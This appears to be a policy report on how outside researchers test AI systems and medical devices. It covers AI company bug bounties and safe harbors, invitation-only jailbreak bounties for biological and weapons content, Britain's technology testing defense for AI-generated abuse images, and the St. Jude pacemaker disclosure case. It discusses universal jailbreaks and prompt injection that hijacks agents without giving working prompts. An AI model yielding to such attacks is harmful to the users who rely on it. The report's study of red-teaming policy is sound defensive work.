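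Attacks below the threshold can still be dangerous. If an injection works one time in ten, an attacker who plants it where 1,000 people's agents will read it can expect to hijack about 100 agents. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which reports to pay for, but it doesn't measure danger well, so a tester who finds an attack that works 10% of the time should still report it.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem submitted with clear steps for reducing it. OpenAI decides the amount. It pays far more for security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that since November a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000 before bonuses. Professional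 testers therefore have good reason to look for security flaws instead of dangerous agent behavior.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The company's examples are getting a model to use rude language or to repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward other flaws, case by case, if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

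### OpenAI's private tests for biological risk

OpenAI pays selected people to attempt jailbreaks involving the most dangerous content. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, in this case a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions without setting off moderation. The version for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 used five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

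Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applies that agreement to all prompts, completions, findings and communications, so testers could not disclose whether they had broken the safeguards.

### Anthropic's bounty and its safe harbor

Anthropic runs a public bounty on HackerOne for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The bounty's policy of May 7, 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email reports of these to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July, gives a different address for the same kind of report. Both addresses may work, but a researcher with an urgent finding would do well to write to both.

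Anthropic requires testers to sign up with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to their requests. This helps Anthropic distinguish testers from intruders, much as advance registration would under the 2024 safe harbor proposal, but it also prevents anonymous testing. Testers must also stay out of other people's accounts, do no more than is needed to prove a flaw, and avoid tools that generate substantial traffic.

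Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy in good faith, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked companies in 2024 to give up that power. Anthropic generally presumes good faith in anyone who follows the guidelines, and reports made before a policy change stay under the old version. But it does not waive its terms of service or promise to leave testers' accounts open.

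The program does not appear to carry either of HackerOne's standard safe harbor statements, since the fields for the older one on security research and the newer one on AI research are both blank in the May policy record. A blank field is not a refusal, but testers should assume that they have only Anthropic's own promise. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) closed an older, unpaid disclosure program whose record did show HackerOne's security statement. That statement refers disputes over good faith to common best practices, while Anthropic's own text for the closed program reserved the decision to Anthropic. Under the current program, Anthropic apparently makes that decision.

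Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to disclose nothing about a flaw, even its existence, until they have written confirmation from the company. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although Anthropic sets deadlines for other companies. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time Anthropic gives them before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest. A model's behavior may take longer to fix than a bug, but the public bounty covers ordinary code, so Anthropic could reasonably accept a similar deadline for flaws in its own code.

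Anthropic has also paid invited participants for jailbreaks. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from the summer of 2024, offered up to $15,000 and described the program as invitation-only "to start", with plans to expand it. The next bounty, in May 2025, paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That program and its successor were also invitation-only (Anthropic, 2025). Both the 2024 and the May 2025 programs tested safeguards that the company had not yet deployed. Testing before deployment keeps attacks away from real users, but the results may not hold for the released product.

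The table summarizes the two companies' rules. OpenAI's terms on conflicting agreements and on threats date from 2023.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public scope | Security flaws, attacks on agents and some other safety flaws | Security flaws in infrastructure and code |
| Private scope | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Universal jailbreaks, mainly for weapons topics |
| Who may take part | Public bounties: researchers who join through Bugcrowd. Biological program: approved applicants | Public bounty: anyone not under US sanctions. Jailbreak bounties: invited researchers |
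| Terms of service | Bounty rules reportedly took precedence over conflicting agreements | No waiver |
| Confidentiality | Security flaws: until a fix or mitigation, then an agreed timetable. Biological program: nondisclosure agreement | Public bounty: until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Top reward | Security: $100,000 before bonuses. Safety: $7,500. Biological jailbreaks: $50,000 | Jailbreaks: $25,000 in 2025 |
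| Good faith | No safe harbor for anyone who uses threats or extortion | Anthropic decides alone |

The entry on OpenAI's terms of service rests on weak evidence. Programmer DD, in *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, summarized the 2023 rules as authorizing tests within scope and overriding any conflicting agreement. SecurityWeek reports that the Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules as the security one, with additions, so the authorization may carry over. The authorization would not cover jailbreaks, which are out of scope. The confidentiality terms for security flaws come from a November policy (OpenAI, 2025) that also excludes model behavior and content.

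### Google, Microsoft and smaller companies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025. Google and Microsoft both welcomed reports of AI flaws as a distinct kind of security issue. Google had a separate program for abuse risks, and Microsoft published a table for grading the severity of AI flaws. Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mainly its criteria for rewards.

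Google excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That makes sense when the user is the attacker, since someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing is responsible for the result. It makes less sense for medical advice, where the user is the patient and a dangerous answer can kill them even if it affects no other session.

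Most companies had much less to offer. Over a third had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Those that did mention them disagreed about what to accept:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
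| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small, but they clearly show that companies accept flaws that give someone data or powers they should not have, and often reject flaws in what the model says. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents. Most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, so bounties tend to leave out the failures that the public reports most often.

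The companies' most common reasons were that a flaw had no demonstrable impact on security, that the model was behaving as expected, and that nobody could reproduce the failure reliably. Amazon described hallucinations as a matter of responsible use with "no clear application security impact". That may be correct, but the company should then send the report to a different team and still protect the tester.

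### Why dangerous content stays private

A company can usually fix a security flaw, and publishing the details afterward does little harm, so it can invite anyone to look for such flaws. A jailbreak may keep working in some form after several attempts to block it, so publishing the details can help attackers for much longer.

Proving that a flaw exists can also be dangerous. A researcher can demonstrate a database flaw with one made-up record, but a tester shows that a biological safeguard has failed by getting the model to produce answers the safeguard should have blocked. Attackers could easily pose as researchers in a public contest, and vetting makes that much harder.

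Anthropic said it chose testers by invitation so that it could give them timely feedback. A company that accepts reports from anyone has to read them all. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub, which Microsoft owns, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. Anthropic's public policy requires a working demonstration of every flaw and lets the company close theoretical reports written by AI.

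These are good reasons for secrecy about weapons, but they apply only weakly to medical advice. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a transcript in which a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to rest until morning, and publishing it could warn other patients. The number of reports would still be a problem, but companies could address it by requiring a standard form and evidence from repeated runs.

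### What critics say about testing by invitation

Longpre and colleagues rank evaluations by how independent the evaluator is, from company staff to contractors to outsiders who don't answer to the company. An invited tester who has signed a nondisclosure agreement is closer to a contractor than to an independent outsider, even if the company pays only when the tester succeeds.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers from the Global South rarely get to do this work. Selecting testers by experience can also exclude people with useful expertise. Anthropic asked applicants for a record in red-teaming or finding jailbreaks. Few emergency nurses have one, although a nurse may be much better than an experienced red-teamer at recognizing deadly advice.

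The company also chooses what outsiders test. Participants in OpenAI's biological program can test whether a universal jailbreak gets the model to answer a fixed set of questions, but they cannot use the program to test whether ChatGPT gives worse advice to patients who write poor English. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that normalizing evaluation on the companies' terms reinforces a narrow purpose that serves developers more than the public.

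The nondisclosure agreement makes the results hard to use, because the public has to rely on OpenAI to report them. If skilled testers attacked a model for months and nobody won the $50,000, that would be decent evidence that the safeguards work. Customers would also want to know if six people won it in the first week.

The companies have a serious argument that confidentiality can give outside testers more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may let evaluators see much more if they cannot take copies away. Companies have already given invited testers access to safeguards before release, which ordinary users never get. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and committed to placing independent evaluators inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much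 control over evaluators' access and notes can undermine their independence. Disputes have already begun over publishing findings from the new arrangement.

Much of this conflict is about how much a nondisclosure agreement covers. A company has good reason to keep successful prompts and the answers they produce secret, because they are what makes disclosure dangerous. It has much less reason to hide that a test succeeded, when the result was reported, or whether the company fixed the problem. OpenAI's terms cover "findings, and communications" as well as prompts and completions, which appears to include all of these facts. A narrower agreement could allow those facts to be published after a fixed period while keeping the prompts and answers secret.

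### Permission to look for bad medical advice

Suppose a physician plans to run 50 invented cases 20 times each to measure how often ChatGPT Health underestimates an emergency. This is not a jailbreak, because the physician will not try to trick the model, and it puts nobody's data at risk, because the patients are invented.

At OpenAI, the physician's best route is the case-by-case clause in the Safety Bug Bounty. Bad emergency advice is plainly a direct path to user harm, but it may have no discrete remedy. If the model understates the urgency of hundreds of different symptoms, the physician can hardly recommend one change that would fix the problem. A crisis alert that fails to appear when a user describes a suicide plan would fit the clause better, because the alert is a separate feature that engineers can repair. In either case, OpenAI would decide after receiving the report, and the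 clause concerns rewards, so the physician would still not know beforehand whether the 1,000 conversations were authorized.

Asking OpenAI for authorization before testing is sensible, but its instructions for doing so are unclear. On a help page, OpenAI refers researchers to its disclosure policy for instructions. In the June 2026 version of that policy, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith and refers them to the bounty, but gives no such instructions. In 2024, OpenAI extended some legal protection to academic research on model safety, which might cover a university physician better than a blogger or a worried parent.

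If the physician tested Claude instead, Anthropic would accept the results by email. But its safe harbor protects research that follows the bounty policy, which excludes harmful answers. The physician could argue that Anthropic invited the report and so must accept the research behind it. Anthropic could answer that it invited people to report problems they "encounter", not to run 1,000 conversations to find them. If the physician automated the test, the ban on tools that generate substantial traffic would add to the uncertainty.

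The legal danger is probably small. Typing questions into one's own account is unlikely to be a crime in the United States, and a company that sued a physician for finding deadly advice would look terrible. Losing the account halfway through the study is a more realistic risk, and an ethics board or university lawyer may also refuse to approve work that lacks written permission. Most clinicians are cautious and have something to lose, so they are among the people most likely to give up.

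A company could remove most of this uncertainty without paying testers. It could authorize anyone to test its public chatbot for harmful advice through their own account, using invented patients and staying within a stated daily message limit, and promise not to suspend them for it. The company could take much of the legal wording from HackerOne's AI statement, but it would have to add the promise about accounts itself.

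## Britain's legal defense for testing whether AI makes child abuse images

A company can invite outsiders to test its model for bad medical advice because producing or keeping a bad answer is not a crime. But in Britain it is a crime to make or possess a sexual image of a child, even if the image comes entirely from an AI model and shows no real child. The company that owns the model cannot waive that law, because the law exists to protect children, so neither a contract nor a safe harbor makes the test lawful. A tester could therefore commit a crime by discovering that a model's safeguards against such images don't work.

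The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers give a permission that companies cannot. Ministers may authorize particular people to test whether technology can produce illegal sexual material, and those people have a defense if they produce some in the process. The Act calls this the technology testing defense.

### Why the government wanted it

Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether AI could make child sexual abuse material. Developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

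The government announced the defense on November 12, 2025, along with new figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), reports of AI-made material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a webpage that may contain one image or many. The number of AI images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

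Later figures are stronger evidence. The IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The IWF then found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

None of these figures shows how much abuse material the testing would prevent. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law, explains that offenders adapt off-the-shelf models to make them better at producing abuse images. A developer may test the original model thoroughly and still be unable to stop someone who downloads and alters it. AISI concedes that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, and is particularly concerned about models that people run on their own machines. Testing probably helps most with services that a company hosts, because the company can repair the safeguards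 for every user at once.

### What the Act allows

Section 111 of the Act lets the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, make regulations that give authorized testers a defense. They must be investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or testing whether people could use it that way. This wording covers tools built by offenders and ordinary image generators, before or after release.

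Prohibited material means anything that could give rise to an offense listed in the Act. The list for England and Wales has twelve provisions, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists. The offenses include making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without their consent. They also include possessing a guide to abusing children, so an authorized test could cover written advice on grooming as well as pictures.

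The same Act creates one of the listed offenses, which is making, possessing or supplying a tool adapted for generating child abuse images. The offense carries up to five years in prison and was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, an investigator may need the testing defense just to hold a copy of such a tool. A safety tester could try to use the new offense's own defense, which covers acts done to prevent or investigate crime, but would have to prove it in court.

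The defense does not cover offenses under the Computer Misuse Act, so an authorized tester who breaks into a company's systems to examine a model would still commit a hacking offense. The tester may therefore need permission from both the state and the company.

The Act does not name any testers. The government has mentioned AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and AISI expects ministers to authorize "a small number of organisations". Civil servants could also qualify, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they do not vote on individual authorizations. The Home Office reasonably wanted to be able to add or change testers promptly, but this leaves the choice of testers to a minister.

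The regulations may set conditions for testers or let the minister set them. They may also let the minister change, suspend or withdraw an authorization, and charge fees to recover the cost of the scheme. They can make breaking a condition a crime, punishable only by a fine. The Act leaves open whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defense, without which the tester could go to prison for possessing the images.

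The Act also sets no limit on how long testers may keep what they produce. An earlier version of the clause mentioned retaining information. The final version covers activities "in connection with" testing, which probably include storage, and leaves the details to the conditions. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult experts on how to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. Testers normally keep their results so that others can check them, but almost nobody else may lawfully view these images. A sensible condition would require testers to destroy the images on a fixed schedule but keep a written record of the model version, date and outcome.

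Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defense. Until ministers make regulations and authorize a tester under them, a tester who produces an illegal image has no more protection than before. Lord Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), and said the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland wanted the defense to apply there too. Ministers must consult those authorities before making regulations on devolved matters.

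### Should testing be a duty?

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, agreed that testers needed a defense but thought it did too little. In a debate on March 2, recorded in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), she called the defense "permission, not obligation". A company that suspects its model can produce abuse images may prefer not to find out, because it would then have to pay for a fix. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, also said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

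Kidron proposed an amendment that would have required providers of online services, including generative AI models, to assess how likely people were to use them to create child abuse images. The text published by the UK Parliament would have given providers covered by the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, two working days to report any risk to the regulator, Ofcom. Kidron said that providers would have had to reduce the risk within 14 days, and that companies outside the Act would have answered to the National Crime Agency.

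The amendment required a risk assessment, which a company could have completed without testing anything. The Conservative spokesman asked what standard the assessments would have to meet, and what would happen if one was superficial. Requiring actual tests would have answered part of this objection, but if ministers authorize only a few organizations, most companies could not lawfully do their own testing and would have to hire one of those few. A duty to test would therefore need a much larger licensing scheme than the one AISI describes.

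Lord Hanson replied that the amendment would duplicate existing regulation and could create legal uncertainty. He argued that the testing defense would help companies meet the risk-assessment duties they already had under the Online Safety Act, and offered a separate amendment to bring chatbots under that Act's rules on illegal content. Kidron objected that officials had told her this offer covered only chatbots and had been unable to confirm that it covered generative models more broadly. If she was right, the government's duplication argument was weak for any image generator outside the Online Safety Act.

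The Lords rejected Kidron's amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). On March 18 they voted 83 to 64 for the government's alternative, which Parliament lists as a power to amend the Online Safety Act. The government thus left any new duty on AI companies to later regulations, as it had with the testing defense.

### The United States

Most leading AI companies are American, and British authorization would not protect them from prosecution in the United States. A developer authorized by Britain could still break US federal law if its engineers in California produced or stored child abuse images.

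Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test for such material. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but a state cannot excuse a federal crime. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had federal authorization to handle the material. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that it would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Anthropic said its experts tested for child sexual exploitation material but did not explain how.

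Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for companies that test their models for abuse images. Pfefferkorn argues that offenders can try anything while company testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much like its 2022 policy on security research, or the president could issue an order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. Pfefferkorn also thinks private agreements between the department and individual companies would not work on a large scale.

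Pfefferkorn would limit legal protection to a company's employees and contractors to keep out offenders who pose as safety staff, but this would exclude most independent researchers. Pfefferkorn has met resistance in Congress from people who don't want to help large technology companies. That concern shouldn't stop those companies from finding dangerous flaws, but it could justify requiring them to fix what they find.

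Congress had apparently not acted by April 2026, when OpenAI asked for similar protection. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that states create a safe harbor for good-faith work against child exploitation, including safety research and red-teaming, but not for negligent or reckless conduct. It also asks the federal government for clear protection for red-teaming that involves images, in cooperation with the Justice Department. OpenAI would benefit from both measures. The paper presents the state safe harbor mainly as protection for AI providers, so an outside researcher might not qualify.

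OpenAI also wants states to make clear that trying to generate abuse material is a crime even if the model refuses. This could help police catch offenders earlier, but a tester's request may look just like an offender's. Without a safe harbor, a tester could face prosecution even when the safeguards worked.

### What licensing gains and whom it shuts out

Britain's scheme requires testers to be authorized before they begin, whereas under a typical safe harbor their good faith is judged after the test. Parliament has listed the permitted purposes, and the minister chooses the testers and can withdraw an authorization if something goes wrong. An offender caught with abuse images cannot simply claim to be a researcher, because the government will know whom it authorized. The testers also avoid the problem that put DeMercurio and Wynn in jail, because Parliament has expressly empowered the minister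 to authorize them.

Academics, journalists and small charities cannot test unless a minister selects them, and fees could discourage those who might qualify. The Act gives nobody a right to authorization, however good their record. It also does not require a developer that tests its own model to publish the results or fix the flaws, although the conditions could require this.

An authorized charity would still depend on the developer in practice. It has no right to examine an unreleased model. If it tested a live service, illegal images might end up on the developer's servers, and the charity's authorization would not necessarily protect the developer. The charity and the developer would probably have to agree on the test in advance, and the developer might need its own authorization.

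Excluding most people is easier to justify here than in other kinds of AI testing. A leaked test image could harm a real child whose likeness it shows, and every tester adds to that risk. There is much less reason to license people who test medical chatbots with invented patients, or to restrict all security research to accredited professionals, as the British government has proposed.

Testers without authorization should put child abuse images out of scope, even when testing for something else, because a model may produce an illegal image that nobody asked for. Their rules should require them to stop testing if one appears and forbid them from copying it, since keeping a copy as evidence may be a crime. The tester should report what happened, without attaching the image, to the company and to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain or the National Center for Missing and Exploited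 Children in the United States.

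## The St. Jude pacemaker dispute and the disclosure rules for medical devices

A tester can harm patients by announcing a flaw that nobody can fix yet. In August 2016, the security firm MedSec told an investment firm about flaws in heart implants made by St. Jude Medical, and both firms stood to profit if St. Jude's share price fell. US regulators later confirmed the flaws. The first fix took more than four months, and the fix for the pacemakers carried a small risk of its own.

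### The report and the lawsuit

St. Jude made pacemakers, which speed up a slow heart, and defibrillators, which can shock a heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Many patients also had a Merlin@home, a bedside monitor that read the implant by radio and sent the data to their doctor. MedSec bought these monitors secondhand, a kind of lawful purchase that the copyright exemption for security research now covers. There is no indication that MedSec attacked an implant inside a patient.

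SecurityWeek noted that St. Jude had a program for receiving reports of flaws. MedSec instead licensed its research to Muddy Waters, a short-seller, which sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. Muddy Waters disclosed in its report, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, that MedSec's pay was tied to the investment profits.

The report, published on August 25, described one attack that made an implant malfunction and another that drained its battery, but withheld the details an attacker would need. It also predicted that St. Jude might have to recall products that earned 46% of its revenue, and that fixing them would take at least two years. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). The company had agreed to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories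 for $25 billion that April.

St. Jude Medical (2016) called the report "false and misleading" the next day and said it would have preferred to see a detailed account first. The Washington Times (2016) reported that a patient sued St. Jude on the same day, saying he would not have had his implant if he had known of the flaws. Researchers at the University of Michigan then reviewed the report and found that it had not proved the flaws existed. St. Jude argued that a video of a supposed crash showed a security feature at work.

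Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016) reports that St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec on September 7, accusing them of spreading false information to lower its share price. The defendants hired the security firm Bishop Fox, which found their claims "by and large, accurate", Lincoln Daily News reported. Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices* reports that Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude, settled the case in early 2018. No court decided whether researchers may profit from a flaw by shorting the manufacturer's stock.

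### What regulators confirmed

On January 9, 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, confirmed that an intruder could use the monitor to reach a patient's implant and then drain the battery or deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. Health Data Management's *FDA finds St. Jude Medical cardiac devices can be hacked* adds that the agency knew of no harm to patients and thought the devices' benefits outweighed the risk.

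St. Jude had a repair ready that would install automatically on any connected monitor. Hemal Nayak, a Chicago cardiologist on MedSec's board, had told patients in the August report to unplug their monitors. Any patient still following that advice in January would have missed the repair.

The pacemakers took longer to fix. On August 29, 2017, the FDA announced an update to the firmware, the software embedded in the device, for 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, credited MedSec with finding the flaws but judged that an attacker would need to be nearby and highly skilled. Muddy Waters had written that "low level hackers" could apparently exploit key flaws. Regulators therefore confirmed the flaws but not how easy they were to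 exploit. The predicted two-year interruption in sales did not happen, because Abbott loaded the new firmware onto pacemakers made from August 28 and doctors could update the old ones without surgery. RAPS reported that Abbott extended the update to defibrillators in April 2018, almost 20 months after Muddy Waters's original report.

### Would St. Jude have ignored a private report?

Justine Bone, MedSec's chief executive, said she feared that St. Jude would sweep the problem under the rug. According to HIPAA Journal, she went to Muddy Waters mainly because St. Jude had already received many warnings about security.

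FDA inspectors later found evidence that supports her. The agency's warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017), described an outside security assessment that St. Jude had commissioned in 2014. St. Jude did not carry the findings accurately into its own risk ratings, so it rated as acceptable several risks that the assessors had found were not adequately controlled. The letter also covered a separate fault that drained some defibrillator batteries early. Presentations to St. Jude's managers and medical advisers in November 2014 stated that no death was directly related to the fault, although in August the company had finished analyzing a device from a related death.

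St. Jude had mishandled a report it paid for, so it might well have mishandled one from MedSec. But MedSec never tried reporting to the company. Instead of trusting St. Jude alone or going to a short-seller, it could have privately told St. Jude, the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security and set a date for publication. Muddy Waters did send both agencies a version of the report, but only around the time of publication. Involving the agencies from the start would have made it much harder for St. Jude to bury the problem.

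MedSec would not have earned a share of any trading profits by going to the regulators. Being paid to find a flaw is not necessarily wrong, since bug bounties also pay researchers for this. But a bounty normally depends on how serious the company judges the flaw to be, whereas a short-seller earns more when investors are more alarmed. Investors would also be less alarmed by a flaw that St. Jude had already fixed, so Muddy Waters had a financial reason to publish before the repair. These incentives are a good reason to be skeptical of the report's more dramatic claims, though they don't make the report false.

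St. Jude's chief executive accused the two firms of "unnecessarily frightening patients", as NS Medical Devices reported. The complaint was fair, though he had his own reasons to play down the flaws. Bone replied that the technical details had never become public. Withholding them made it harder for attackers to copy the work, but did nothing to reassure a patient who had just read that a stranger could stop their pacemaker from working properly. Until January, that patient could do little except unplug the monitor, which would also stop it from sending data to their doctor. It is not known how many patients did so. Muddy Waters itself wrote that it knew of no imminent threat to patients.

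A private report might not have avoided the problem entirely. If MedSec had reported to St. Jude on August 25 and waited the customary 90 days, it could have published on November 23, before any repair was available. Medical devices can need a longer period of secrecy than ordinary software, or one that lasts until patients can do something useful about the flaw.

### The risks of the repair

The pacemaker update took about three minutes in a clinic, during which the device paced the heart at a fixed 67 beats per minute. The FDA's safety notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, gave malfunction rates from St. Jude's earlier updates. The pacemaker lost its settings in 0.023% of cases and stopped working completely in 0.003%. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have caused about 107 to lose their settings and 14 to stop working. The FDA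 therefore advised doctors to consider updating the devices of pacemaker-dependent patients where temporary pacing was available. It advised against replacing the devices as a precaution.

Two years later, Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported complications in 0.032% of more than 406,000 updates to pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide, or about 130 cases. Most were discomfort from backup pacing. About 16 devices needed further surgery, and roughly one patient fainted. Abbott estimated that a quarter of its active devices had received the update. Some of the others were new enough to have come with the software, but many patients evidently did not have it. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which only 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures.

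Nobody has publicly documented an attack on a patient through these flaws. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, reviewed all 18 of the FDA's cybersecurity communications from 2013 to January 2025 and found that the agency had no reports of injuries or deaths. So the only physical harm on record from this episode came from the repair. The repair may still have been justified, because an attack might look like an ordinary device failure and go unrecorded, and the update was meant to prevent future attacks. But the risk of surgery was about one in 25,000, so the update was worthwhile for an individual patient only if it prevented at least as large a risk from attackers. Abbott and the FDA thought it did and continued to recommend it.

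Public pressure can also make a repair more dangerous by rushing it. In the 2017 warning letter, the FDA criticized St. Jude's response to a third-party report dated August 25, 2016, the date of the Muddy Waters report. St. Jude released its repair for the monitor before it had finished investigating the cause, and without confirming that it had finished checking that the new software worked and did not adversely affect the device. The FDA did not blame the publicity, but a company under attack from a short-seller has a reason to hurry.

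### The FDA's rules on disclosure

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* came out in December 2016, four months after the MedSec dispute began. It recommends that manufacturers adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and acknowledge reports from researchers. It also recommends that they rate each flaw by how easily someone could exploit it and how badly that could hurt a patient, then decide whether the risk is controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled.

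A manufacturer normally has to report an uncontrolled risk to the FDA. FDAnews' *Final Guidance Addresses Medical Device Cybersecurity Reports* (2017) and Mondaq set out the conditions under which the agency does not intend to enforce that requirement:

- Nobody knows of a death or serious injury connected with the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, the manufacturer tells its customers and users, identifies temporary protections and plans a repair.
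- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw.
- It belongs to an organization through which companies share information about such threats.

Under the 30-day condition, users may hear about a flaw a month before it is repaired. MedSec's critics objected to disclosure before a repair, but in this case the manufacturer discloses the flaw and advises users on what to do in the meantime. The limits do not bind researchers. A manufacturer that needs longer can report to the FDA instead, as St. Jude would have needed to, since its pacemaker update took a year.

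Congress required disclosure planning for many new devices when it added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act through a spending law for 2023. The FDA's current guidance on that section is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3. Before selling a device covered by the section, the manufacturer must give the FDA a plan to find and address flaws "in a reasonable time", including through coordinated disclosure. The FDA considers that such disclosure could cover flaws found by outside researchers as well as by the manufacturer. The manufacturer must also provide a list of the device's software components. It must fix known unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule, and critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

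Section 524B would have given MedSec a clearer way to report vulnerabilities to St. Jude, and it would have given the FDA a plan to hold the company to. But it places duties only on manufacturers. It does not protect researchers from lawsuits, set a date after which they may publish, or authorize anyone to test a device.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers submit penetration test reports stating who did the testing, how independent the testers were, and the scope, duration and methods. It suggests testing at regular intervals after release, such as once a year. That may be too infrequent for a medical chatbot whose developer changes the model every few months. The guidance also says that changing an algorithm without changing the software's structure or connections is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. That is sensible for a pacemaker but doubtful for a language model, because retraining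 alone can make the model easier or harder to jailbreak.

### Which AI products count as medical devices

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Software alone can qualify. Because the test depends on intended use, two chatbots built on the same model can have different legal status if one company offers a diagnosis and the other offers general information.

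Section 524B applies only to a "cyber device", which is a device that includes software validated, installed or authorized by the manufacturer, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA considers even a device with a USB port able to connect to the internet. Almost any online AI product that counts as a medical device would therefore be a cyber device too. But the duties begin only when the manufacturer submits one of several kinds of application to market the device or a modified version of it, so they don't apply to a device that is exempt from such applications.

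The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including some tools for administration, patient records, healthy living and decision support. An AI note-taking tool that only turns a consultation into a draft record is probably not a device. If it also suggests a diagnosis that the doctor did not mention, its maker has to consider the rules on decision support.

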